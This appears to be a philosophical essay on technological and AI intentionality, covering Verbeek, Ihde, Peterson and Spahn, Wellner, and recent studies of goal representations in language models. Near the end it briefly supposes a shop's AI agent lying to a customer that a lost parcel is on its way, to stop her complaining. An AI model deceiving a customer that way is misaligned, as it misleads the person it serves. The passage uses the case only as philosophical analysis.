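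Answerability seems too strict as a test of original intentionality. A dog barking up a tree may believe that there is a cat in it, and a toddler who points and says "doggy" is talking about the dog, but nobody holds either answerable. Someone could reserve original intentionality in the full sense for answerable creatures, but the dog's belief would still be about the cat without anyone giving it that meaning. A language model might have this more modest kind of aboutness.

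Philosophers also disagree about whether meaning or answerability comes first. To hold his friend to her claim about the train, the man has to understand what she claimed, which suggests that meaning comes first. But some philosophers think the meaning of a sentence consists in what it commits a speaker to and what would justify it, so a speaker who can't make commitments can't mean anything in her own right.

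Answerability is also hard to recognise in a machine. A shop's AI agent might record its promises, give reasons for them and withdraw any it can't keep, and the shop might take away its authority to issue refunds if it breaks one. This is much of what we expect of an employee. But the shop may only be adjusting the agent, as people adjust a thermostat that gives wrong readings, and a thermostat isn't answerable for anything. We would need to know whether the agent understands its promises as promises before we could tell whether it is answering for them or merely being adjusted.

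## Verbeek's composite intentionality

Verbeek starts from situations in which someone experiences the world with the help of a device, and asks what the person and the device each contribute. The dispute over original and derived intentionality instead treats the machine and the people around it as rival sources of meaning. Verbeek uses "intentionality" to mean directedness, as phenomenologists do. He adds that nobody has access to a "world in itself", because any attempt to grasp it turns it into a world for us, which devices help to shape.

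### Ihde's four relations

Verbeek builds on the work of Don Ihde, the American founder of postphenomenology, which studies how particular technologies shape people's experience. In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde distinguished four relations between people and technologies. A man wearing glasses looks through them and soon stops noticing them. He looks at a thermometer and interprets a number to learn that it is cold outside, without feeling the cold. At a cash machine, he deals with the device itself, a little as he would with a bank clerk. While he works, he doesn't notice the air conditioning, but it affects the conditions in which he experiences everything else.

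Postphenomenologists write these relations as short schemes. An arrow stands for a person's directedness, brackets group things, and a dash stands for a connection that Ihde did not analyse further.

| Relation | Scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | Glasses |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Thermometer |
| Alterity | human → technology (– world) | Cash machine |
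| Background | human → (– technology – world) | Air conditioning |

Ihde also noticed that devices are selective in ways people are not. Suppose two friends record their conversation in a café. At the time they hear each other and hardly notice the coffee machine, but on the recording the machine nearly drowns them out. People focus on the sounds that matter to them, whereas the recorder picks up whatever vibrations reach its microphone. Ihde said that the recorder has a different intentionality for sound than a human listener does.

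### Mediated, hybrid and composite intentionality

Verbeek (2008), in *Cyborg intentionality*, used the recorder to extend Ihde's scheme. He distinguished three forms of intentionality that combine human and technological elements.

The first is mediated intentionality, in which a person is directed at the world through a device. It covers all of Ihde's relations except the one with the cash machine, where the person deals with the device itself. A woman on the telephone hears a friend in another city, which she could not do without the telephone. Verbeek concludes that her experience is not entirely human, though she is still the one who has it.

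In hybrid intentionality, the technology merges with the person's body. Verbeek's examples include antidepressants, pacemakers and microchips implanted to improve vision. He writes this relation as (human/technology) → world, with a slash because the two contributions can no longer be separated. Someone who wears glasses can take them off and compare, but someone on antidepressants cannot separate her own contribution to her mood from the drug's. However, *Embodying a translation technology* argues that the experience of people with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, is hard to categorise in Ihde's and Verbeek's terms. Part of the implant is inside the body, yet its wearer can switch it off and notice the difference.

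Composite intentionality arises when the device has a directedness of its own, which adds to the person's. Ihde's scheme for the thermometer has a dash between technology and world. Verbeek replaces it with an arrow:

human → (technology → world)

The dash shows only that the thermometer is somehow connected to the air. But a hygrometer on the same wall is connected to the same air and measures humidity instead of temperature. Similarly, a spectrograph picks out frequencies of light, and an ultrasound scanner picks out how things reflect sound. The second arrow represents this selectivity. The first represents the person who looks at the result and is therefore directed at how the device is directed at the world.

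But the two arrows stand for different relations. The man reading the thermometer experiences something, whereas the thermometer only responds to its surroundings. His experience can also be directed at something that doesn't exist, such as Anna Karenina or a frost that never comes, while the thermometer can respond only to what is actually warming or cooling it. Verbeek puts "experience" in quotation marks when he applies the word to technologies, so he probably doesn't mean that thermometers have an inner life. If so, a device's "directedness" is selective response, and most people would accept that thermometers respond selectively.

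Verbeek illustrates composite intentionality with the work of Dutch artists. Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight, with exposures of several hours. Passing animals, the movement of leaves and ripples on a lake leave no trace, so only what lasts appears in the picture. Verbeek calls this augmented intentionality, because the camera extends human vision to show the landscape as we might see it if we never had to blink.

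The artists' group De Realisten makes stereographs, pairs of photographs that a viewer sees as one three-dimensional image. They photograph objects of the same shape but different materials, such as wood and bronze. Through the viewing equipment, the pair looks like a single object in which the two materials have merged, which could not happen in reality. Verbeek calls this constructive intentionality, because the viewer and the equipment together produce something that has no original. He also says radio telescopes construct reality when they turn invisible radiation into a visible image of a star. The star exists, so a constructed image can still tell us about something real.

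### The broad sense and the ultrasound scan

Redaelli points out that Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology* (2011) uses "composite intentionality" in two senses. The narrow sense refers to the relation with two arrows. The broad sense covers all use of technology, because intentionality is always distributed over the people and things involved. Glasses have composite intentionality only in the broad sense, since they do not produce a representation for the wearer to look at. The narrow sense presupposes the broad one, but someone could accept that a thermometer responds selectively to temperature without accepting that all human intentionality is partly technological.

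The main example of the broad sense is obstetric ultrasound. *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Redaelli, 2022) recounts it from Verbeek's work. A scan can reveal many congenital defects before birth, so the foetus becomes a possible patient and its parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Once the scan is available, refusing it is also a decision, for which parents may feel responsible. Verbeek therefore describes moral decision-making as "a joint effort of human beings and technological artifacts".

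Verbeek claims that the parents' choice, and their roles in making it, would not exist in this form without the scanner. But he denies that technologies are moral agents in the way people are, or that anyone should hold them morally accountable. The parents still make the decision, and the designers are still responsible for what they can foresee.

Verbeek doesn't think that the scanner has an intention to act, either. He distinguishes the ability to form intentions from directedness, and argues that forming intentions requires directedness, because nobody can intend to do something without being directed at the world and interpreting it. But a scanner's directedness doesn't imply that it intends anything. Redaelli thinks that Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn overlook this when they object that artefacts have no intentions, and agrees with Mark Coeckelbergh that Verbeek invites such objections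 by writing about the "moral agency of things".

"Directedness" is ambiguous too, because Verbeek also explains technological intentionality as the *directing* role that technologies play in people's actions and experiences. The ultrasound scanner is directed at echoes, and it directs parents towards a choice. A technology can do one without the other. A thermometer in an empty house responds to the temperature but guides nobody, while a speed bump guides drivers without detecting anything. The ultrasound example is persuasive partly because the scanner does both. Peterson and Spahn would object that directing people's actions and experiences is not intentionality.

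### What an image model is directed at

Redaelli thinks that composite intentionality suits generative AI especially well, and uses the image generator Midjourney as an example. A user types a short description into the chat service Discord, watches a bot display the picture as it develops, and can then ask for changes. Redaelli finds the programmers' intentionality in the system they built and the user's in her description. Redaelli also attributes intentionality to the system itself, because the picture is original and more than a combination of earlier ones, and the user could neither fully predict it nor have seen it without the system's contribution.

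In Verbeek's scheme, the user is directed at the picture, and the picture results from the model's directedness at a world. It is less clear what that world is. One way to find out what a device is directed at is to change things and see which changes affect its output. If a boat in a harbour sinks, the next photograph of the harbour will not show it afloat. But if every boat in every harbour sank, an image model given the same prompt and seed would still produce the same fishing boats at dusk. By contrast, an AI system that detects tumours in X-rays fits Verbeek's scheme easily, because its output depends on the patient's body.

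Changing the prompt changes the picture, but if the prompt is the model's world, the user is looking at a response to her own words, and the second arrow points back to her. The training pictures also matter, since a model trained only on oil paintings would produce a different harbour. Wellner (2024), in *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, accordingly replaces "world" with "dataset" in the schemes for AI, so the basic sequence becomes "I – algorithm – dataset". This is an improvement, but the finished model runs on weights set during training and does not use the dataset itself, although Redaelli suggests it does when he describes the bot as "comparing" tokens with training data. Wellner also warns that datasets contain more and more output from other AI systems, which makes them a less direct record of the world.

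Constructive intentionality does not require an original, so we need not search for a world. It therefore fits an invented harbour best, though imperfectly. De Realisten photographed real pieces of wood and bronze, and Verbeek writes that the artists *gave* their camera its intentionality, so the camera's intentionality is derived from theirs. Likewise, if the user asked for boats, the intentionality behind the boats in the generated picture is derived from the user's. Nobody asked for the black cloud, which came from the seed, and this is the kind of surplus Redaelli has in mind. But the cloud shows only that the picture contains something no person intended. To show that the model was directed at something when it produced the cloud, we would have to find something, other than the random static, that the cloud was a response to.

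### Chatbots as instruments and as others

A chatbot can be part of more than one of Ihde's relations. Suppose a man asks one when his train leaves, and it looks up the timetable. He reads the answer much as he would read a thermometer, and his interest is in the train. The chatbot's answer depends on the timetable, so the two-arrow scheme fits. If the chatbot answers from its training alone, it is more like a thermometer showing a year-old reading.

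The woman who confides her fear of the interview is dealing with the chatbot itself, not using it to find something out. This fits Ihde's alterity relation, in which a device is a "quasi-other". Dolls and cash machines can also play this role, but they respond in a limited way or not at all. Wellner thinks chatbots need their own relation, which she calls "Her", because they keep up a dialogue like one between people. She points out that such a dialogue may also serve a purpose, such as getting the user to buy something.

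The woman might move between the two relations in a single conversation, by asking what the company does and then saying again that she is afraid. Postphenomenologists can easily accept this, because they hold that a technology has different uses and meanings in different settings (multistability). But it means that the scheme describes an episode of use, not whether the chatbot has composite intentionality in general. The chatbot has it in the narrow sense when someone learns about the world from what the chatbot has detected, and always has it in the broad sense, as glasses and speed bumps do.

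The alterity relation also leaves open whether the device is actually an other. Ihde uses "quasi" to acknowledge that people can treat a device as an other without believing that it is one. The arrow runs from the woman to the chatbot, and the scheme doesn't show whether the chatbot understands her or tries to calm her.

### Technology as a third pole

Dmytro Mykhailov and Nicola Liberati think that Verbeek has not gone far enough. In *Back to the technologies themselves* (2023), they object that all these schemes have two poles, the human and the world, and place technology between them. They argue that even in composite intentionality, the device's directedness matters only as an addition to a person's. They want to treat technology as a third pole, with an activity of its own.

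They also separate two notions that postphenomenologists often treat as one. Intentionality gives a direction, and mediation transforms someone's experience according to that direction. An ultrasound scanner that picks out echoes has a direction even when nobody is looking at the screen, but it mediates only once somebody looks. This distinction makes Verbeek's "directedness" less ambiguous by reserving the word for what the device is directed at and using "mediation" for its effect on people.

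Mykhailov and Liberati use Husserl's later work on passivity to explain how a device can be active by itself. An object is "passive" in Husserl's sense if what it does requires no activity from the person who experiences it. Their main example is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Newer systems monitor the patient's brain, detect abnormal signals and send electrical pulses to suppress them without her noticing. Her tremor stops, and her sense of what her body can do may change. One patient felt so strong that she tried to move a large pool table and nearly disabled herself permanently. Mykhailov and Liberati conclude that in such cases human intentionality becomes part of the technology's, and not the other way round.

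In earlier work they applied Husserl's ideas to computer programs and to generative adversarial networks. Once a programmer has written the source code, other programs translate it and connect it to whatever it needs to run. They see these connections as an example of what Husserl called an object's "outer horizon", its links with its surroundings. Husserl also held that every object has an "inner horizon" of aspects that nobody can perceive all at once, such as the back of an apple and its taste. They argue that a generative adversarial network, with its millions of parameters, likewise always contains more than its programmers and users perceive, and they describe such systems as almost "alive".

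The brain implant is a good example of selective response without human attention, but the argument from horizons proves too little. An apple also has an inner horizon, and the table it lies on is part of its outer horizon. If this is enough for intentionality, then apples have it, as Mykhailov and Liberati seem willing to accept, and we learn nothing special about generative models by calling them intentional. Having hidden aspects is also different from being directed at something. The two networks are a more specific reason to speak of direction. One produces pictures, the other classifies pictures as real or generated, and during training the first changes in response to the second's output. This is still a selective response like the thermometer's, though far more elaborate.

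### Reversing the arrow

Wellner changes the schemes differently. She argues that technological intentionality is so strong in the presence of AI that the arrow should point at the person instead of away from them. This gives four new relations, one for each of Ihde's.

| Ihde's relation | Wellner's counterpart | Scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Algorithmic bodily relations | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | A gate that opens only for faces it recognises |
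| Hermeneutic | Maximum opacity | I ← (algorithm – dataset) | A newsfeed that an algorithm selects and orders |
| Alterity | "Her" | I ← algorithm (– dataset) | An email program that suggests replies |
| Background | Background collection | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | Analysis of someone's browsing history |

In one of Wellner's examples, when users typed "I'm meeting an investor next week", Gmail suggested the reply "Do you want to meet him?" and never offered "her". Google explained that most investors are men. But a system that always picks the most common pronoun will suggest "him" every time, even if a sizeable minority of investors are women. She adds that the resulting emails go back into the data and reinforce the pattern.

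Wellner also cites an experiment in which Ali and colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting. Facebook's system delivered the advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was over 90% men, and those for janitors to one that was over 65% women. The experimenters had not asked for this split, so it is good evidence that an algorithm can steer what people see in ways its user did not intend.

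The evidence supports a claim about power, however, whereas Ihde's arrow stood for attention. Ihde's arrow ran from the man to the thermometer's reading because he was attending to it, while Wellner's runs from the algorithm to the user because the algorithm affects her. The face-recognition gate fits both meanings, since it picks out a face and also controls whether that person may enter. In the Gmail example, the program responds to the words on the screen and affects what the user writes, but it need not be directed at *her* in any further sense. Wellner uses the schemes mainly to show regulators where the risks are, and for that purpose it may be enough to know whether the algorithm influences the user or the reverse.

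### Language models as extensions of human agency

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, attributes intentions to people but argues that language models help form them. The "4E" approach holds that thinking is embodied, embedded in its surroundings, enacted through activity and extended into tools. Noller proposes adding "extension relations" to Ihde's list of human–technology relations. A language model in such a relation becomes part of how someone thinks and acts, so it is neither a mere tool nor a quasi-other.

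Suppose the woman spends the evening preparing with the chatbot. She describes a project she once led, the chatbot suggests presenting it as an example of leadership, and she decides to open the interview with it. On Noller's account, she has the intention, but its content developed through the exchange. A notebook could have stored her plan but not responded to it. He thinks this responsiveness, which works through language rather than a body, distinguishes language models from earlier aids to thought. He also warns that many digital systems serve their owners' commercial interests, which may differ from the user's.

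This accounts for much of what impresses people about chatbots without crediting them with intentions. Noller says that machines have no intentions and that we should look for responsibility in the combination of people and AI, not in the machine alone. He also makes the stronger claim that language models help constitute human agency rather than influence it from outside, and he needs a way to tell the two apart. If a friend had made the same suggestion about the project over the telephone, we would normally say that he influenced the woman's plan, not that he became part of her agency. The case that the chatbot extends her agency would be better if she relied on it constantly and could no longer plan without it.

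### The human share

Composite intentionality adds a technology's directedness to a person's, which may suggest that the person contributes something purely human. Pavanini (2024) raises this objection against hybrid intentionality in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, and it may also apply to composite intentionality.

Pavanini has three objections. First, hybrid intentionality fits badly with postphenomenology itself. Ihde thought that something a user can no longer distinguish from herself, such as a medical drug, no longer counts as a technology in his analysis, and Verbeek's own method requires a distinction between people and technologies. Second, Pavanini doubts that modern technologies merge with the body in a new way. He asks how an antidepressant differs in this respect from a traditional medicinal infusion, or an implant from a denture or a tattoo. His third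 and most fundamental objection is that Verbeek describes intentionality as something that used to be "exclusively human" and that technology has only recently reached, which presupposes a human core that existed before technology.

Against this picture, Pavanini draws on the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk, who hold that technology made us human. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, half a million years older than the earliest known members of the genus *Homo*. Once toolmaking became common, natural selection favoured skilled toolmakers, and cooking changed our digestion. On this view, there is no original human intentionality that exists apart from technology.

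The historical argument is convincing, but Verbeek could accept most of it. He mentions Stiegler's view with some sympathy at the start of his article. In the sentence that Pavanini criticises, he writes that intentionality used to be one of the *concepts* that belonged to the exclusively human realm, which can be read as a remark about how philosophers used the word rather than about what people were once like. Pavanini's comparison of antidepressants with infusions is harder to answer, because Verbeek does present the merging of bodies and technologies as a recent development.

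Composite intentionality is less vulnerable. When a man reads a thermometer, we can distinguish his contribution from the thermometer's even if his depends on other technology. He can read numbers only because he grew up in a society with writing, and he may be wearing glasses. The scheme requires only that the two contributions differ on this occasion. Redaelli makes a similar point when he describes composite intentionality as a result of the association between people and machines and "not merely a summation". But if neither contribution exists apart from the other, as he suggests, it becomes harder to say what belongs to the machine, and we would have to give up Mykhailov and Liberati's third pole.

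## Peterson and Spahn's case against intentionality in artefacts

In March 2010, two suicide bombers killed 39 people in the Moscow metro. Most people would blame the bombers, and perhaps those who helped them, but nobody would blame the bomb. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, open with this case because they think Verbeek's philosophy of technology conflicts with it. If technologies add a directedness of their own to what people see and do, they may seem to have a share in people's moral agency too. Peterson and Spahn reply that technologies have nothing that deserves to be called intentionality. They set out Verbeek's view as an argument:

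1. Technological artefacts actively co-shape people's being in the world.
2. Humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence.
3. Technologies have an intentionality.
4. So "moral agency is distributed over both humans and technological artefacts".

Verbeek never presented the claims in this form. Peterson and Spahn collected them from his writings of 2005 to 2008 and inferred that the first three support the last. They note that if everything with intentions is a moral agent, the conclusion follows from the claim about intentionality alone. They doubt that Verbeek assumes this, because it would make the other premises superfluous. The assumption is also implausible, since a cat stalking a bird intends to catch it but does nothing morally wrong. Peterson and Spahn therefore examine the premises one at a time.

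### Activity and separate existence

Some argue that artefacts are active because they mediate what people perceive and do. A thermal camera shows where a house is losing heat but hides the colour of the front door. Revolving doors keep out the wind but also people in wheelchairs, which their designers did not intend. Peterson and Spahn accept that technologies have such effects, which people often cannot foresee. But they think the door itself is passive and only the person who decides to make or sell it is active.

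The designer's decision explains why the building has a revolving door, but not why the door excludes wheelchair users, since no designer decided that it should. This gives Verbeek some reason to look beyond designers, but it doesn't show that the door is active. The door excludes wheelchair users because its compartments are too narrow, and a fallen tree across the entrance would have the same effect. An outcome that no person intended need not have been intended by anything else.

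Taken literally, the claim that humans and technologies no longer exist separately is false, because a solar-powered satellite would last for decades if humanity died out tomorrow. Counting the knowledge of how to build and operate a technology as part of it doesn't support the claim. That knowledge would disappear with us, but so would our knowledge of the weather and Saturn, which exist separately from us.

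Peterson and Spahn think Verbeek more probably means that technology blurs the line between active subjects and passive objects. On this reading, an ultrasound scan gives the foetus a new status, as a person and a possible patient. They object that this view confuses how people come to hold a belief with what justifies it. Many people's moral opinions depend partly on what the Pope says, whether they follow him or react against him, but those people and the Pope still exist separately. A scan may likewise change what parents believe about a foetus without changing what it is. Peterson and Spahn add that a good argument for moral agency in artefacts should not require people to stop distinguishing how things seem from how they are.

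Peterson and Spahn leave out the second half of the sentence they quote about separate existence. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) writes that humans and technologies do not exist separately any more "but help to shape each other in myriad ways". The satellite example does not count against the claim that they shape each other. But that claim is much weaker, and it is equally true of the Pope and his followers, who do not form a single moral agent.

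The objection about justification also leaves out part of the ultrasound example. The scan gives parents a new decision to make, which changes their situation as well as their opinions. Peterson and Spahn can accept this, because creating new options does not make the scanner an agent.

### The Alpine path and the telephone

Verbeek argues for intentionality in artefacts with an example from Ihde. A fountain pen is slow, which gives a writer time to think over each sentence, while a word processor makes it easy to change words afterwards. Verbeek concludes that these tools have "an intentionality, a trajectory that promotes a specific kind of use". Peterson and Spahn agree that the tools influence writers but compare them to a man-made path through an Alpine valley. The path has a trajectory too and encourages people to walk one way rather than another, but it doesn't perform intentional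 actions.

Verbeek also points out that we cannot always trace an artefact's function back to its designer's intentions. Peterson and Spahn's example is the telephone, which they say its inventor designed for people who were hard of hearing. People then found other purposes for it. We can explain this change in use by what people wanted and what the telephone could do, and attributing intentionality to the telephone would add nothing to the explanation.

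The example of the path shows that a thing can influence people without intending anything. Verbeek had already written in 2005, in a passage that Peterson and Spahn quote in a footnote, that things "do not have intentions" and cannot bear responsibility for what they do. He used the "intentionality" of a word processor to mean its trajectory, so the example may seem to show only that he chose a misleading word.

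But the choice of word matters if the argument depends on it. Most philosophers think moral agency requires the ability to form intentions. If "intentionality" means only a trajectory, the third premise is true of pens and paths but doesn't support a conclusion about moral agency. The premise would give some support if the word meant having intentions, but it would then be false, because pens and paths don't have any.

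### The Weak Neutrality Thesis

Many people think of artefacts as neutral means to human ends. Peterson and Spahn distinguish two versions of this view. According to the Strong Neutrality Thesis, artefacts are never moral agents, are never morally responsible for their effects, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. They defend the Weak Neutrality Thesis, which keeps the first two claims and drops the third.

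Peterson and Spahn give the example of a terrorist who presses a red button on a suitcase, intending to set off a small atomic bomb and kill ten million people. In one case the bomb explodes, and in the other the suitcase contains no bomb and nothing happens. The terrorist has the same intention both times, but anyone who thinks consequences matter at all will judge the two actions differently. The presence of an artefact can therefore affect the moral evaluation of an action, although the bomb is not an agent and bears no blame.

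The Weak Neutrality Thesis lies between the Strong Neutrality Thesis and the "Moderate View" of Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers. Like Peterson and Spahn, Illies and Meijers deny that artefacts are moral agents, but they hold that an artefact can make a whole situation morally better by adding good options, such as a mobile phone that lets people keep in touch with distant relatives. Peterson and Spahn reply that only actions are right or wrong, and that an option doesn't make anything better if nobody ever takes it. Their own example seems to conflict with this reply because it appears to compare two situations. They answer that it compares two instances of one general type of action, pressing the button.

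The thesis gives artefacts no special moral role, since other things can also affect how we evaluate an action. If someone pushes a boulder off a cliff, for example, it matters whether there are hikers below. Peterson and Spahn would welcome this, since they think technologies affect our actions much as storms and volcanoes do. In *Different approaches to the moral status of AI*, Redaelli (2023) thinks that the thesis fails for AI, partly because AI systems can absorb biases from their data. But the thesis allows for at least some cases of bias. If a judge relies on a biased program to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, the bias affects how we should evaluate the judge's decision, even if the program is not a moral agent.

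### Verbeek's replies

In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Selinger introduces a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's *Moralizing Technology*. In the symposium, Peterson distinguishes the two senses of "intentionality" more carefully than he and Spahn had. He thinks it may be plausible that artefacts have "directedness toward reality", if someone can spell out what that means. But he calls this a weak sense of the word and doubts it has any moral importance.

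To show why, Peterson replaces "technologies" with "mountains" in a passage where Verbeek argues that technologies have a share in intentionality because they help to shape new experiences. The argument works just as well, since climbing the Matterhorn gives people experiences they could not have had otherwise. Yet nobody thinks the mountain has a morally relevant form of intentionality. Meijers had suggested to Peterson that artefacts, unlike mountains, have an intentional history because people make them on purpose. Peterson agrees, but says that Verbeek's criterion does not include this history and that Verbeek has not explained why it would matter morally. He adds that people do not pass their intentions on to the things they make.

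Verbeek replies that directedness is the central concept of phenomenology and hardly a "weak" form of intentionality. He says he never attributed moral intentions to technologies. He claims that they affect how people are directed at reality, and so help to shape people's moral intentions. He then accuses Peterson of assuming that artefacts matter morally only because of the human intentions behind them. He argues that ultrasound is a counterexample, because nobody developed it to change how parents decide about abortion.

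This accusation is mistaken. Peterson considered whether someone else could use intentional history to rescue Verbeek's theory, and he rejected the idea. The Weak Neutrality Thesis does not depend on intentional history either, since a bomb affects the evaluation of pressing a button whatever the bomb's makers intended. Verbeek's restated claim also does not exclude mountains, because an avalanche on the Matterhorn may force a guide to decide which of two climbers to save, and so help to shape the guide's moral intentions.

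Verbeek could have given a better answer by using his narrow sense of composite intentionality, which applies to thermometers but not to mountains. But that sense also excludes binoculars, which Verbeek lists among the artefacts with a share in intentionality.

Verbeek returned to the dispute in "Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology", his chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's 2014 collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. He repeats that technologies shape people's intentions by affecting how they see the world, and says he wants to distinguish between humans and technologies without separating them. This version doesn't imply that an artefact would vanish without people, so the satellite is not a counterexample to it.

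The chapter adds cases in which technology affects intentions more directly. One is a "persuasive mirror", a screen with a camera that shows users how they will look in future if they keep their present habits. Verbeek says it induces intentions. Another is a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in his brain. With the stimulation on, he could move much better, but he began affairs and spent too much money without realising how he had changed. With it off, he was bedridden, and in that state he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could switch it on and be protected from himself. Verbeek attributes the intentions he had under stimulation to a hybrid entity, half human and half technology.

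These cases show that a device can change what people intend, sometimes drastically, but not that it contributes an intention of its own. Peterson and Spahn compared technology's effects on perception with those of heavy drinking, and the comparison works here too. Alcohol can also lead people into affairs and reckless spending, but we don't conclude that the alcohol had a share in their intentions. Verbeek might reply that the electrodes are more closely integrated with the patient than alcohol is with a drinker. That would be a reason to treat patient and device as one system, but not to think that the device intends anything.

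### What the two sides still disagree about

Neither side thinks that ordinary artefacts have intentions to act, though Peterson allows that artefacts may have directedness in some sense. Both sides also agree that technologies influence people's decisions. Much of their disagreement about "intentionality" therefore disappears once they say which sense of the word they mean.

Peterson and Verbeek still disagree about who or what acts. When one person shoots another, Verbeek attributes agency to the combination of person and gun, without denying that the person is responsible. Peterson objects that this gives one shooting two agents, the person and the combination, and asks why Verbeek does not add the gun as a third. He considers the comparison with a bank and its chairman, which can both be agents. But he says they are responsible for different actions, whereas Verbeek assigns the same action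 to both the person and the combination.

Verbeek denies that he needs two agents. He says moral agency comes about through the interaction of people and things, so neither has it alone, but people can still take responsibility for what they do with technology. Van de Poel objects to this sort of reasoning. Even if the combination of person and technology has intentionality, it doesn't follow that the technology has part of it, just as it doesn't follow from "I can think" that my leg can think. Verbeek answers that things can have a share in moral agency without being moral agents. This clarifies his conclusion but doesn't answer the objection, because he still needs to explain what a thing's share consists of, beyond its influence on the person.

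The dispute about agency makes little practical difference to blame, since both sides would hold the person who fired the gun responsible. Verbeek thinks it matters for design. He argues that engineers who regard ultrasound as a neutral instrument will find it harder to anticipate its effects on parents' decisions and to design it accordingly. But the Weak Neutrality Thesis also gives engineers a reason to consider such effects, and neither side offers evidence on whether they would notice more of them by thinking in Verbeek's terms.

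Peterson and Spahn also disagree with Verbeek more fundamentally, about reality. Verbeek holds that people only encounter a world that they and their technologies have helped to shape, while Peterson and Spahn think we must assume a world independent of our perceptions to explain how beliefs can be false. Philosophers could settle this disagreement either way without learning whether any machine has intentions.

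### From paths to AI agents

Peterson and Spahn discussed bridges, bombs and word processors, not generative AI. According to Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), Peterson still regards AI as a tool. He says that AI can produce the same decisions as people, but that those decisions have a different "causal history". He also says that AI lacks free will and that developers or users are to blame for any harm. In 2012 he complained that Verbeek had not explained why an artefact's history should matter morally. He now needs to explain why a decision's history should matter morally, unless by "causal history" he means the process that leads to a decision, which researchers can study.

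The comparison with the path applies fully to image generators. If a generator usually puts fishing boats in its harbours, its users may come to imagine harbours that way, but this doesn't show that the generator has an aim, just as the route walkers take doesn't show that the path has one. Likewise, the woman may have slept better after reading that she would be fine, but this doesn't show that the chatbot was trying to reassure her. The other objections also apply. If people start using a coding assistant for company in the evenings, we can explain the change by what they want, as with the telephone. The chatbot may convince the woman that she is well prepared, but whether she *is* depends on what she has done to prepare.

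Unlike a path, a chatbot produces sentences, and these may be about her interview. But that would not show that the chatbot intends anything by them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Grindrod's use of Millikan's theory of meaning. Even if the theory applies to language models, it does not settle whether they use words intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people ascribe to them.

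The best candidates for intentions are agents that choose between actions. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue that the case for neutrality rests on passive artefacts such as bridges and razors. Unlike a bridge, an artificial agent ranks the available options and selects one. They are answering Joseph Pitt, another defender of neutrality, but the point also applies to Peterson and Spahn's claim that only designers are active. The designers of a shop's agent decided to build it, but they did not decide that it should write to the courier this morning before refunding a customer.

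Selection alone is too weak a test, because a coin-sorting machine also selects. The contrast with the path would be clearer if the agent's choices depended on an internal representation of its goal. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming. Following Bratman, they required a goal to be in place before the action, to allow different means, and to persist while the model carries it out.

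They gave the model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and recorded the output of 122 attention heads just before it began the next task. They then fed this output into a separate run of the model, which had no other information about the task, and asked it what was happening. The answers matched the upcoming task at least 90% of the time, counting partial matches, when the output came from three tokens before the code for that task began. When the researchers transferred the output from a Python program to a C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for the same task about 87% of the time. So the heads carried information about what to do that was not tied to one particular way of doing it.

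The goal also persisted, though perhaps not as it does in people. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps recomputing the goal by comparing its instructions with the code written so far. Their evidence is that when they changed what the heads picked up from the instructions halfway through a task, the model switched to a different one.

A path to a mountain hut has no internal state that represents the hut, and nobody could transfer its destination to another path. It also does not change course if a landslide blocks it. The models in the study were not much better at this, since they did not reliably overcome unexpected obstacles. Some coding agents are less like a path in this respect, because they try another approach when a test fails.

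Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on mazes drawn in text. In some, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 trials. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. It may have learned to treat keys as worth having, so "it wants to reach the goal square" does not fully describe its behaviour.

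The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, though probes alone can't show that the model used it.

The objection that influence is not intentionality is much weaker for such agents, because the evidence for intentionality no longer consists of effects on users. The telephone is also a poor comparison, because if the parcel-tracking service is down and the shop's agent writes to the courier instead, the agent has found another means to the same end without anyone putting it to a new use.

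None of this helps Verbeek much. He meant his claim about intentionality to cover thermometers and binoculars, and we can't learn anything about those from a represented goal in a coding model. He also locates intentionality in relations between people and technologies, but the model would represent its next task even if nobody used the result. The satellite example also becomes a bigger problem for a literal reading of his claim about separate existence, because an agent could keep answering customers' complaints after everyone at the shop had died.

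The evidence is more useful to a defender of the intentional stance, who can predict that the agent will look for another way to trace the parcel. It also partly meets Block's demand for evidence about how a machine produces its behaviour. Searle would still say that the agent's goals have only derived intentionality.

The Weak Neutrality Thesis could survive even if some agents have intentions, because having intentions is not enough to make something a moral agent. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that her parcel is on its way, although its records show the parcel is lost. If it does so to stop her complaining, it may intend to deceive her. Peterson could accept this and still maintain that the agent is not responsible for the lie, because it has no free will.

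## Coeckelbergh on the language of machine agency and on how machines appear

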